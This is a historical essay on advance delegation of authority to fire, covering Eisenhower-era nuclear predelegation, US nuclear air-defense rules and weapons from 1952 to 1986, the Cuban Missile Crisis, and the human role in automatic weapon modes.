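# Authority to fire given in advance: nuclear predelegation, air-defense rules and automatic weapon modes as precedents for machine-speed war

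## Why militaries give permission to fire in advance

Predelegation is permission that a superior gives in advance to use a weapon without a further order once stated conditions are met. The term comes from nuclear planning, where it describes a president telling chosen commanders in advance when they may use nuclear weapons on their own. The practice is far older, and Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a comparison of nuclear and cyber command, cite naval captains who sailed with written orders for events beyond their government's reach. Warships and air-defense batteries now work under similar instructions about incoming missiles. Since the 1980s, crews have often passed part of this permission to a machine by switching on a mode in which the weapon selects targets and fires at them until someone stops it.

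All of these arrangements exist because an attack may leave no time to ask a superior for permission to fire and no working line to reach one.

### Who holds the authority, and what does the firing

Launch authority is the right to order the use of a nuclear weapon or a long-range missile. In the United States the President alone holds it, unless he has delegated it. Engagement authority is the right to order fire at a particular target, usually an aircraft or a missile, and is held much lower in the chain of command. Dave Deptula, a retired US Air Force general whom Feaver and Geers quote, wanted engagement authority to go to "the people who are closest to the problem". Rules of engagement are standing orders that set when, and against whom, force is permissible. An officer can hold engagement authority and still break the rules of engagement by shooting at a target they prohibit. Air-defense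 crews also work under a weapons control status, which sets how sure of a target's identity they must be before they fire.

Delegation ordinarily runs down a chain of command. A president authorizes a general, who may pass the authority on to a colonel (sub-delegation). Each person who receives the authority can look at the situation and decline to shoot.

An officer who switches on an automatic mode keeps the authority to fire instead of passing it to a subordinate. In effect, he has already used that authority, on targets he has not seen and by criteria that somebody settled earlier. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates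 it.

People run the two things together because both end in a shot that no superior approved at the time. But either can occur without the other. A lieutenant with a shoulder-fired missile and wide permission has delegated authority and no automation to speak of, while a captain who shares his authority with nobody can still turn on an automatic mode. They also fail differently. The lieutenant may panic or exceed his orders; he may also hold fire, sensibly, because something about the approaching aircraft looks wrong for an attack. The machine setting treats every radar track that fits the criteria alike, including the kind of track that its designers never thought of. (Feaver and Geers run into the same distinction in cyber defense, where they suspect that even a commander with permission in hand would be too slow, and that the response itself may have to be automatic.)

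A person's role in controlling a weapon is usually described in relation to "the loop", and Scharre and Horowitz (2015) use these terms to sort weapons in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch or intervene. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive systems with an on-the-loop mode, such as the American Aegis system on warships and the land-based Patriot. These systems protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz caution that the supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to stop the ones after it.

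American policy also does not require a person in or on the loop, though some readers of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons thought it did. According to Work, the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets up a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including fully autonomous weapons.

### Seconds for a ship, minutes for a president

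How short is the time, really? For a ship under attack by a low-flying missile, geometry gives most of the answer. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the sea curves away beneath it, so a missile close to the water stays hidden until it is fairly near. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies about √(2*Rh*) away. The atmosphere bends the beam slightly, and engineers allow for this by taking the Earth's radius as 4/3 of its true value, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* explains. That makes *R* about 8,495 km and the distance to the horizon 4.12√*h*, in kilometres for a height in metres. A target above the surface adds a horizon distance of its own:

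*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*<sub>radar</sub> + √*h*<sub>target</sub>)

A ship's radar at a height of 20 m can first see a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). The table gives the time left for a missile slightly slower than sound (300 m/s) and for a fast one (850 m/s), with two other starting points for comparison.

| Where the clock starts | Distance | At 300 m/s | At 850 m/s |
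|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the horizon of a ship's radar at 20 m | 28 km | 92 s | 32 s |
| Missile crosses the horizon of an aircraft's radar at 3,000 m | 235 km | 13 min | 4.6 min |
| Ship's gun opens fire | 2 km | 6.7 s | 2.4 s |

The aircraft's figures are upper limits. Most airborne radars lack the power to detect small objects at such ranges, as RF Cafe notes, and weather can also shorten the ship's detection range. Still, the middle row shows that the shortage of time depends partly on where the sensors are.

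In those 92 or 32 seconds, the crew must notice the track, identify it, choose a weapon, and leave time for an interceptor to reach the target. If the officer in charge spends 30 seconds reaching a superior and getting an answer, the slower missile comes 9 km closer. The faster one comes 25.5 km closer and is then about 2 km away, where the gun is due to open fire. There is no time to consult a superior once the gun is due to fire, and almost none for a person to approve each burst. A supervisor who wants to stop the gun from hitting the wrong target has the same few seconds.

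A nuclear attack on the United States by intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would unfold more slowly. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out the sequence for a Russian launch. A satellite sees the missile's plume after one minute. By minute 4 the warning teams must say how confident they are that the threat is real. Over the next five minutes staff notify the President and connect whichever advisers they can reach, and then the head of US Strategic Command has about a minute to brief him on the threat and his options. The President has seven minutes to deliberate, from minute 10 to minute 17. He then gives his order, his identity is checked, a launch message is sent and the crews make their own checks. American missiles leave their silos from minute 22, and the first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives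 a looser bound of 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together, because it subtracts only the time for launch procedures, which take twelve minutes for submarine missiles and two for ICBMs.

A ballistic missile launched from a submarine near the coast has a shorter distance to fly, so it gives less warning. How much less varies, but Blair's sequence allows a rough estimate. If the flight were ten minutes shorter and every other step stayed the same, the President would have to decide by minute 7, two minutes before his briefing begins. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines offshore would probably hit before any sensor detected them.

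This deadline applies to one option, launch under attack, which means firing the ICBMs after the enemy has launched and before his warheads land. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying that the procedure is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and has no room for debate. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), plays down the urgency. It argues that a president can always decline to fire, that submarines on patrol would survive, that bombers could move given enough warning, and that only the missiles in silos must be either fired or lost. It adds that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. In most of the situations that Chambers and colleagues consider more likely, such as a response to nuclear use in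 a regional war, the president would have hours or days to decide.

So a short warning does not force anyone to predelegate. The United States responded to the half-hour warning by bringing the question to the President faster and building forces that could wait for his answer. Speed has its own risks, since false alarms also arrive fast. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display a false attack. Officers caught both errors before they reached a presidential decision. The ship cannot wait for such a decision, because 32 seconds is too short for any conference procedure.

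### No one left to ask

A second reason for giving permission in advance, which has little to do with reaction time, is that the enemy may kill the people who could give the order or cut their communications. Planners call this decapitation. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, which referred to "the urgency of time and circumstances", were loose enough to cover both reasons, but the two call for different arrangements.

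When permission is given in advance because time will be short, the subordinate can observe the condition for firing, such as a missile on his radar. His superiors are still alive and can withdraw the permission the next day. When permission is given in case the leadership is killed, the condition is partly that the commander has stopped hearing from them, and he has to decide whether the president is dead or a cable is broken. He may have hours to decide, but nobody can correct him if he is wrong.

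Feaver and Geers compare predelegation with two other ways to maintain command of nuclear forces if the president is killed or cut off. Under succession, the presidency passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet. A nuclear attack on Washington could kill or isolate many of them at once, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Devolution would instead pass military command down the ranks from the secretary of defense. Its legal basis is weak, and if communications failed, recovered and failed again, several people might each believe they were in command. Predelegation avoids some of these problems because the general acts on an order the president actually gave, and the president keeps legal authority and can resume control if communications are restored. It also costs very little compared with a communications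 network built to survive a nuclear war.

Giving permission in advance requires trusting the commander who receives it. To act when he can reach nobody, he must already have everything he needs to issue a valid launch order, including the codes. Feaver and Geers conclude that he can therefore also make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him.

### Always, never, and civilian control

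That problem is part of what scholars of nuclear command call the always/never dilemma. Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without a valid order. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. For example, a permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also block a valid order if everyone who knows the code is dead.

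Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians keep tighter control of nuclear weapons than of any others, and so call the problem a trilemma. On paper, predelegation strengthens civilian control, because the President writes the conditions and can make them as narrow as he likes. In a crisis, though, an officer decides whether the conditions hold, and officers and politicians may want different things. A commander who is about to lose his forces will be tempted to use them, while a president might accept the loss to keep the war from growing. Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegation helps with "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control, and that this is tolerable only if commanders keep strictly to its terms. They think the case for it is stronger with defensive weapons, which are useful only for a very short time and would explode mostly in American and Canadian airspace.

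Conventional air defense poses the same problem. The crew should always stop an incoming missile and never shoot down an airliner or one of their own aircraft, but a setting that makes them more likely to stop the missile can also make them more likely to hit the wrong aircraft. One such mistake does less harm than a mistake with nuclear weapons, but crews have far more chances to make it.

### Five questions for every case

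We can compare cases as different as a general with nuclear authority and a gun on a destroyer by asking the same questions about each.

1. Who holds the authority? The answer should name a rank or a post, and say whether the holder may sub-delegate. Where a machine does the firing, it should say who may switch the mode on.
2. What triggers it? An attack under way is a different trigger from a warning of one, or from a loss of contact with the capital. Feaver and Geers observe that conditions drafted in peacetime concern scenarios that their drafters can only dimly imagine, so some room for interpretation is unavoidable, and with nuclear weapons nobody wants much of it.
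3. What does it cover? This means which weapons, against which targets, and over whose territory.
4. Who supervises? Someone may be watching and still lack the seconds or the information to intervene.
5. How does it end? Revocation, the withdrawal of delegated authority, can come by order, by a time limit or condition written in at the start, or by a physical control. In theory nuclear authority reverts to the President as soon as reliable communication returns. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis.

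The evidence on these questions is uneven. For the nuclear cases, it consists mainly of declassified American orders and memoranda, many of them public only since 1998 and some still partly blacked out. For the air-defense systems, manuals and technical descriptions show how designers and commanders intended crews to use the equipment, but not necessarily how crews used it. Accident investigations come closer to showing actual practice, but they exist only because something went wrong, and they cannot yield an error rate unless it is also known how long the system ran safely in the same mode. The other sources are experiments on people who supervise automatic systems and a body of theory.

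Some of the secrecy is deliberate, because revealing too much about the arrangements shows an enemy how to get around them, though revealing a little may deter an attack on a government's leaders. Presidential delegations of authority are supposed to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, but the nuclear ones never have. Chambers and colleagues put the operational details of their study in a classified annex. As of 2017, according to Feaver and Geers, the public did not know whether any American commander still held predelegated nuclear authority, or under what constraints.

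## Nuclear weapons for American air defense, 1952 to 1986

The officers defending the United States against bombers were the first in the American military to hold standing permission to use nuclear weapons. Until 1956, every use of an atomic weapon needed the President's explicit approval. That April, Eisenhower gave the air-defense forces approval in advance, and they seem to have kept it for about twenty years. The historian Christopher Bright covers this history in his book *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era*, which he adapted for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Heyday of Nuclear Air Defense* (2012). Many of the documents he used appear in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

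### From the 1952 policy to the 1956 authorization

In the early 1950s, a fighter or an anti-aircraft gun had a poor chance of hitting a fast, high-flying bomber. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, one bomber that got through might destroy a city. A nuclear warhead made up for poor aim because its blast would reach aircraft that an ordinary rocket would miss. The Air Force's Air Defense Command was so eager for such a weapon that it proposed having its fighters toss ordinary atomic bombs at the bombers before a small warhead existed. The Air Force dropped this idea after tests in 1954, according to Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, the command's own history of the subject.

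In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended making nuclear warheads "the major armament" of American air defense. The panel wanted crews to attack bombers as soon as the warning system identified them, while the bombers were still far from their targets. It thought the time after detection would be too short and confused to get the President's permission, so it also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

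Eisenhower agreed fourteen months later. A partly blacked-out order, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, lists the three documents on which the arrangement rested:

- the "Policy Statement on Interception and Engagement of Hostile Aircraft", approved on 24 September 1952;
- the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense", approved on 19 April 1956 (the National Security Archive gives 18 April);
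- the revised "Interception and Engagement Instructions and Procedures" of 7 December 1956, which put the authority into effect.

The air-defense forces had no nuclear weapons in 1952, so in practice the first document applied only to guns and conventional rockets. The second let the same forces use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and the third came out less than a month before the first of those weapons entered service. The order that lists these documents is part of the wider instructions Eisenhower issued to senior commanders between 1957 and 1960, and it did not change the air-defense authority.

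The authorization was supposed to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who led the Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD), disclosed it in an interview with *U.S. News and World Report*. Asked whether he needed the President's permission to fire an atomic rocket, Partridge replied that the President had already approved the use of "any weapon at our disposal if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". The documents suggest that the disclosure was deliberate, since the Pentagon had cleared the interview and CONAD had used it to brief other journalists, although Bright's magazine article calls it accidental.

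Hardly anyone reacted until the *New York Times* cited the interview in October 1958. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, then asked why CONAD was still discussing the matter a month after a Pentagon message had withdrawn permission to do so. Partridge said he had disregarded the message because it was unclear whether it applied to his command. The Pentagon was withdrawing only permission to talk to reporters, but it failed because it sent a vague message to a commander who also held nuclear authority.

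### What made an aircraft hostile

The authorization let commanders use nuclear weapons against an aircraft that "commits a hostile act" or one that was "manifestly hostile in intent". Neither phrase is much help to a man at a radar screen. The working definitions are in a CONAD regulation of 13 May 1957, approved by the Departments of State and Defense, which NORAD's *Historical Summary July 1956* describes in detail. (NORAD is the joint command that the United States and Canada set up soon afterwards, with CONAD as its American part.)

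An aircraft that committed a hostile act and presented "a clear and present danger" to the United States counted as hostile without any further decision. Canadian rules, which closely matched the American ones on this point, defined hostile acts as using weapons, opening bomb-bay doors on the approach to a vital area, dropping parachutists who were not in distress, and laying mines.

Intent was harder. If an aircraft lacked a proper flight clearance and presented a clear and present danger, a commander could declare it hostile in any one of five circumstances:

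1. it carried the military insignia of a known enemy, or of a nation causing an air-defense emergency;
2. it was in a coastal identification zone, on a course that would take it over the continental United States;
3. it failed to meet the standards for identification after a warning that an attack was probable or imminent;
4. the pattern of incoming aircraft showed beyond reasonable doubt that an attack was in progress, and the aircraft seemed to belong to it;
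5. intelligence indicated that attacking aircraft or weapons were on their way, and the aircraft seemed to be one of them.

An airliner that had strayed in from the Atlantic without a clearance would have met the second condition. The requirement of a clear and present danger protected it, but that was a matter of judgment. The last two conditions allowed a commander to treat an aircraft as hostile because of what other aircraft were doing or because of an intelligence report, before it had done anything itself.

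Commanders down to the level of CONAD's divisions could declare an aircraft hostile, as could naval commanders operating in the coastal zones. A division covered a large region; the commander of the 30th, for example, controlled the missile defenses of both Detroit and Buffalo. NORAD mentions the arrival of "special weapons", the military's term for nuclear ones, as a reason for writing the new rules, but describes no separate chain of approval for firing them. Together with Partridge's remark about "any weapon at our disposal", this suggests that a division commander could make it permissible to fire nuclear weapons at an aircraft by declaring it hostile.

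Under CONAD's definition, engaging an aircraft could begin with visual signals, radio calls and warning bursts, and ended with destroying it if those failed. In Canada, engagement meant shooting the aircraft down, and a more senior officer had to order it. Unless the aircraft had committed a hostile act or the sector was under the highest warning, only the head of Canada's Air Defence Command or his deputy could give the order. An American division commander also needed Canadian permission before his missiles engaged a target over Canada.

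Missile and gun batteries operated under four states of fire, the forerunners of today's weapons control statuses. The normal state was "weapons tight", which limited batteries to targets that were hostile by declaration or by their own acts. A division commander could impose "hold fire" to let friendly aircraft pass, or let a senior director at a radar center order it for him. A director's order lapsed automatically unless the commander confirmed it immediately. If communications in the sector failed completely, the local anti-aircraft commander set the state of fire himself. The drafters of these rules were evidently more worried about batteries failing to fire during an attack than about their firing at the wrong aircraft.

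### The weapons

The Air Force had three nuclear weapons for this work. Their yields were small by the standards of the time. (A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released roughly 13 of them.)

| Weapon | Description | Yield | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (MB-1) | Unguided rocket fired from an interceptor, range about 10 km | 1.5 kilotons | Storage built for about 3,150 |
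| Bomarc | Guided missile launched from the ground, range 400 km, later 800 km | 6.5 kilotons | About 409 in the US Air Force at the peak |
| Nuclear Falcon (GAR-11) | Guided missile fired from the F-102 interceptor | 0.5 kilotons | About 1,900 by early 1965 |

The fourth weapon, the Army's Nike Hercules, was a ground-launched missile with a shorter range than Bomarc, and it defended particular cities and bases. Bright found that air-defense weapons made up as much as one-fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961. Their exact number was still secret when he published in 2010.

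The first of these weapons was Genie, an unguided rocket with a timer that set off the warhead. On 1 January 1957, fifteen F-89J interceptors stood ready with it, nine at Hamilton Air Force Base near San Francisco and six at Wurtsmith in Michigan. The command estimated that Genie had a 92 percent chance of destroying its target, based on 34 probable hits in 37 firings at drones, all without nuclear warheads. By mid-1963 the Air Force had fired only one with a nuclear warhead, over Nevada in July 1957.

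The nuclear Falcon had a worse problem, an unreliable fuze. In tests between May and July 1962, the missile's guidance worked well, but the fuze that was supposed to trigger the warhead near the target failed about half the time. Ray reports that squadrons had been receiving the missile with live warheads since 1961, because the command wanted a larger nuclear arsenal. So in the autumn of 1962, perhaps half of the Falcons on alert would have failed to explode at their targets.

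### Keeping the weapons on the ground

Eisenhower's authorization was broad, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff limited it by barring interceptors from flying with a live Genie except in the highest state of alert or an actual air-defense emergency. After 1960 the highest state of alert was DEFCON 1, on a scale of defense readiness conditions that starts at 5 in normal times.

One of the interceptors' main jobs in peacetime was to inspect aircraft that radar operators could not identify. Under the rule, pilots on these flights carried only conventional missiles. Each F-89J squadron kept two aircraft with conventional missiles on five-minute alert and two more with Genies on thirty-minute alert. Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Dispersal* confirms this arrangement and its expansion in 1962, when squadrons put a third of their aircraft on alert at fifteen minutes or less. The two aircraft on five-minute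 alert still carried no nuclear weapons.

This was probably the most important safeguard, because in peacetime it kept a pilot with a nuclear rocket from meeting an aircraft he might mistake for an enemy. The command disliked it, and in 1957 asked the Joint Chiefs to let armed F-89Js fly identification missions "in case unknowns proved to be hostile", as Ray puts it. It argued that crews could clean up the plutonium if an aircraft crashed. The Joint Chiefs refused. This safeguard did not apply to Bomarc and Nike Hercules missiles, which left the ground only when fired. The state of fire and the rules about hostile aircraft limited their use instead.

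Other precautions guarded against accidents and unauthorized use. Ground crews wired and sealed the arming switches in the cockpit, and a pilot was to break the seal on his armament selector only after confirmation that hostile aircraft were present. A Genie could not arm itself until it had flown some distance from the aircraft. From 1959, at least two qualified people had to be present whenever anyone had access to a warhead. Inspectors visited each nuclear unit at least every eighteen months, and a mistake with an inert training rocket counted against the squadron as if the rocket had been real.

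The two-person rule could not apply in flight aboard the F-102 and F-106, because both were single-seat aircraft. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has written on nuclear accidents, observes in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that only the pilot's determination and training then stood in the way of the weapon's use. The seals and switches could prevent a pilot from firing by accident but, unlike a permissive action link, could not stop one who had decided to fire.

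The command's safety record was good but depended partly on luck. On 27 May 1959 at Ellsworth Air Force Base, the explosive bolts that let a pilot jettison his rockets fired by themselves and released a live Genie. It would have hit the ground if its loading trailer had not been underneath. Engineers traced a series of such failures to short circuits in the blankets that warmed the rocket motors.

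On 7 June 1960 a vessel of high-pressure helium burst in the fueling system of a Bomarc at its base near McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, starting a fire that enveloped the missile. The warhead partly melted and left radioactive metal on the shelter floor, but it did not explode, and checks over 66 square miles outside the base found no contamination. Inspectors had passed the unit's nuclear safety procedures four days earlier. The accident bears on delegation only indirectly. Nobody had ordered or attempted a launch, and the helium vessel would have burst even if the President alone had held authority to fire. But a country that wants its crews ready to shoot at once must keep fueled missiles and warheads together near its cities.

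### October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis tested the arrangement because American planners had prepared for bombers from the north, while Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba could reach Florida from the south. The area had few defenses against them, according to McMullen, Volan and colleagues in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*. The one Air Force interceptor squadron permanently based there had moved to Massachusetts in 1961, and by January 1962 a detachment of four F-102s at Homestead had taken over part of its work. On 24 October 1962 General John Gerhart, the commander of NORAD, ordered a mobile Nike Hercules battalion to travel by train from Texas to the Miami area.

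The rules of engagement for Florida came from the plan of the head of Atlantic forces and allowed only high explosive. Gerhart objected in a cable to the Joint Chiefs, writing that if Soviet bombers came in from Cuba it was "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability". He asked whether the Florida plan changed the nuclear authority he already held. He also pointed out that most of his Nike Hercules sites had no high-explosive warheads.

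The Joint Chiefs answered that the defense of Florida was to be non-nuclear, but that commanders could use nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. Outside Florida, the existing authority still applied.

Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, an Army deputy chief of staff on duty in the Joint Chiefs' war room, then asked his subordinates whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. He was mostly right. The sites had 68 conventional warheads, two at each of 34 sites, but the battalion on its way to Florida had them on all 72 of its missiles and could obey the order. The National Security Archive concludes from this exchange that top defense officials had wanted a conventional response without realizing how far the plans relied on nuclear weapons. One general's question is thin evidence of what all of them knew, but it gives the conclusion some support because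 he was a senior Army officer asking about the Army's own missiles.

The shortage of conventional missiles also limited where Washington could withdraw the authority to fire nuclear ones. The Joint Chiefs could forbid nuclear fire around Miami because they had just sent conventional missiles there. A nationwide ban would have left the sites on Parker's list with two shots each.

Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs set aside their own rule against flying with nuclear weapons and let the command disperse its armed interceptors to secondary airfields at DEFCON 3, two steps below the level that the regulations required for such flights. The command was following plans it had drawn up in 1961 to keep a missile attack from catching the interceptors at their home bases. By Ray's count, 169 nuclear-armed interceptors from 28 squadrons went to 16 bases. Over the weeks of the crisis, interceptors carried 707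 nuclear weapons on 517 flights, and ground crews loaded and unloaded some 2,200, without a serious accident. The command also waived the spacing rules for armed aircraft at the crowded airfields.

Ray credits the safety program for the result, and he has a point about the handling of weapons. But the pilots were now sitting in nuclear-armed aircraft at unfamiliar airfields, expecting a war.

At around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the Duluth base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the signal for an imminent attack instead. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, which draws on Sagan's book, adds that commanders had told the crews there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3.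 The pilots therefore believed that a war had begun, ran to their F-106s and started the engines. Dan Barry, one of the pilots, recalled in 2009 that he almost expected to see incoming missiles. In the version told in NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander who had realized the mistake drove onto the runway to block the takeoff.

The pilot's recollection supports Sagan on the alarm and the rush to the aircraft. The command's account of the dispersal, in Ray, does not mention the episode, and the detail of the car on the runway rests on Sagan and popular retellings of his account. If the story is broadly right, the F-106s still had to take off and find a target before they could use a weapon, and the pilots were under orders to wait for confirmation that the target was hostile. But any aircraft they met over Wisconsin that night would almost certainly have been American. In an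 ordinary week, sending up nuclear-armed aircraft because of the same wiring fault would have broken a standing rule, but that rule was not in force that week.

After the crisis, the command asked for permission to send up nuclear-armed interceptors on identification missions at DEFCON 3, which would have ended the separation between aircraft that investigated and those that carried Genies. It was still waiting for an answer in mid-1963.

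### Why this permission was easier to give

A nuclear rocket fired by mistake over Michigan, unlike a bomb dropped on Russia, would not in itself be an attack on the Soviet Union. The Killian panel also thought that the people below would be safe, because the warheads were small and would explode high up. It estimated that if the defenders fired every weapon they had, the total yield would be about that of a single strategic bomb, and the added radioactivity would be "of no consequence at all".

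The estimate of total yield was plausible. The numbers in the table above, which come from different years, add up to about 8.3 megatons without the Army's missiles. That total is within the range of yields of the largest American bombs of the period. The assumption about height is weaker. During the live Genie shot in 1957, five officers stood directly under an explosion at 18,000 feet and reported a rush of air and a clap like thunder. But bombers can fly low, and the command knew it. In 1962 it tested the nuclear Falcon, without its warhead, against drones at altitudes down to 2,000 feet. A half-kiloton explosion at that height over a town would have been much more dangerous to people on the ground than the Genie shot was.

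The public accepted the weapons with little protest. The Pentagon announced the deployment in early 1957, and newspapers and elected officials mostly approved. Foreign governments were harder to satisfy. In 1958 the Air Force and the Army planned to fire live Genies and Nike Hercules over the Gulf of Mexico, at least 25 nautical miles from any populated area. Eisenhower called off the Gulf tests after his secretary of state had consulted Cuba and Mexico. He had already given officers permission to use the same weapons over American cities in an emergency. For years, Canada did not agree to store Genies at Goose Air Base in Labrador, where an American squadron had aircraft ready to carry them. The squadron planned to have the rockets flown in instead, but inspectors found in a 1959 exercise that this would take at least six hours.

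Air defense shrank as the Soviet Union came to rely on missiles, which these weapons could not stop. The nuclear Falcon was out of service by April 1972, and the last Bomarc bases closed by that October. Bright's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine says the government is believed to have rescinded the advance authority in about 1976, presumably because so few weapons remained. He cites no order, so both the date and the reason are uncertain. The Air Force still had 200 Genies in 1983 and retired the last by 1986. If the 1976 date is right, the Air Force kept nuclear-armed interceptors for another ten years without the advance authority that the Killian panel had considered essential.

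## Eisenhower's instructions to senior commanders and their later history

Eisenhower's air-defense authorization let officers fire nuclear weapons at bombers over North America. A second set of instructions, which he and his staff worked on from 1956 to 1960, went much further. It let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American forces overseas, and to strike the Soviet Union, if an attack kept them from getting an order from him.

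The historian David Rosenberg mentioned the arrangement in print in 1983, and the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, first asked for the documents in 1993. Peter Roman wrote the basic study of the subject, "Ike's Hair Trigger" (1998), without seeing the general instructions. Burr (2001) published the 23-page document after a government appeals panel released most of the text. Roman asked why civilian leaders had willingly given up some of their control over nuclear weapons and accepted more danger. Part of the answer seems to be that Eisenhower trusted the few men he chose and thought careful wording would keep them within bounds.

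### From guidelines to orders

In March 1956 Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments to draft a policy on advance authority to use nuclear weapons, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Two State Department officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to agree to such authority for the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack prevented contact with the President.

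A week later, on 22 May 1957, Eisenhower approved an "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons". James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarized it the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The authorization repeated the air-defense authority and added new uses: defense of the United States against attack from the sea, defense of American forces abroad against the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. But no commander could act on the new parts until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the President had approved them.

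Eisenhower met officials from both departments on 27 June 1958 to settle their disagreements. The State Department saw a great political advantage in the President keeping control of nuclear weapons himself, but Dulles did not press the point, and the main dispute was over the rights of allies. Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority would go. He said that giving a "local commander" this authority "would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for a fast response might require more delegation. He later insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred.

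Eisenhower approved the instructions by early 1959, subject to revision, and kept revising them until May 1960. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that he had drafted some of the language himself. He wanted nothing in the instructions that gave the military "license" to use nuclear weapons, and asked Gates to brief the commanders so that they all understood the text the same way. Around the end of the year the Joint Chiefs of Staff turned the general text into a separate order for each commander.

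### Who could act

The Joint Chiefs called the holders of this authority "Authorizing Commanders". They included the heads of SAC, European Command and Atlantic Command. Feaver and Geers say there were up to seven, all three- or four-star generals or admirals.

The May 1957 authorization had allowed the authority to extend, where necessary, no lower than the commander of a numbered field army, fleet or air force, such as the Seventh Army in Germany. The Pentagon's 1958 draft added the heads of joint task forces of similar standing. Eisenhower narrowed this in December 1958. According to the National Security Archive, he did not want a senior commander to pass the authority down to an officer like the head of the Seventh Army without specific presidential approval.

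### What counted as an attack

The drafters defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces. They gave examples, which Burr lists from the final version:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States;
- an attack by missiles, bombers or strafing aircraft on a major American force;
- a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupied;
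- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

The word "major" was meant to exclude border clashes and stray shots. Lay found passages in the 1958 draft that were looser than its definition. One gave as an example of an attack a submerged submarine that was trying to enter a major American port but had not yet fired. Another let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft that attacked his forces belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether, in a war in the Middle East, the attacker might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

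Most of these examples do not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and the President could not be reached in time, the head of European Command could have ordered the first use of nuclear weapons. Burr thinks Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it because NATO already planned to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in central Europe. Eisenhower could be more cautious when he made the decision himself. In the 1958 Taiwan crisis, he ordered that the first response to a Chinese attack be conventional.

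The clearest outline of the rules comes from McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. In March 1964, Johnson approved an updated version, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. That September, Bundy described four situations in a memorandum, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (National Security Archive, 1964).

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the President first? | What he may attack |
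|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from the air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union, with strategic weapons |
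| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom to act alone where the damage would be smallest. Bundy saw in this a principle he traced to Eisenhower, that nuclear weapons that hit only military forces, high in the air or far out at sea, were a much less serious matter than those that would kill civilians.

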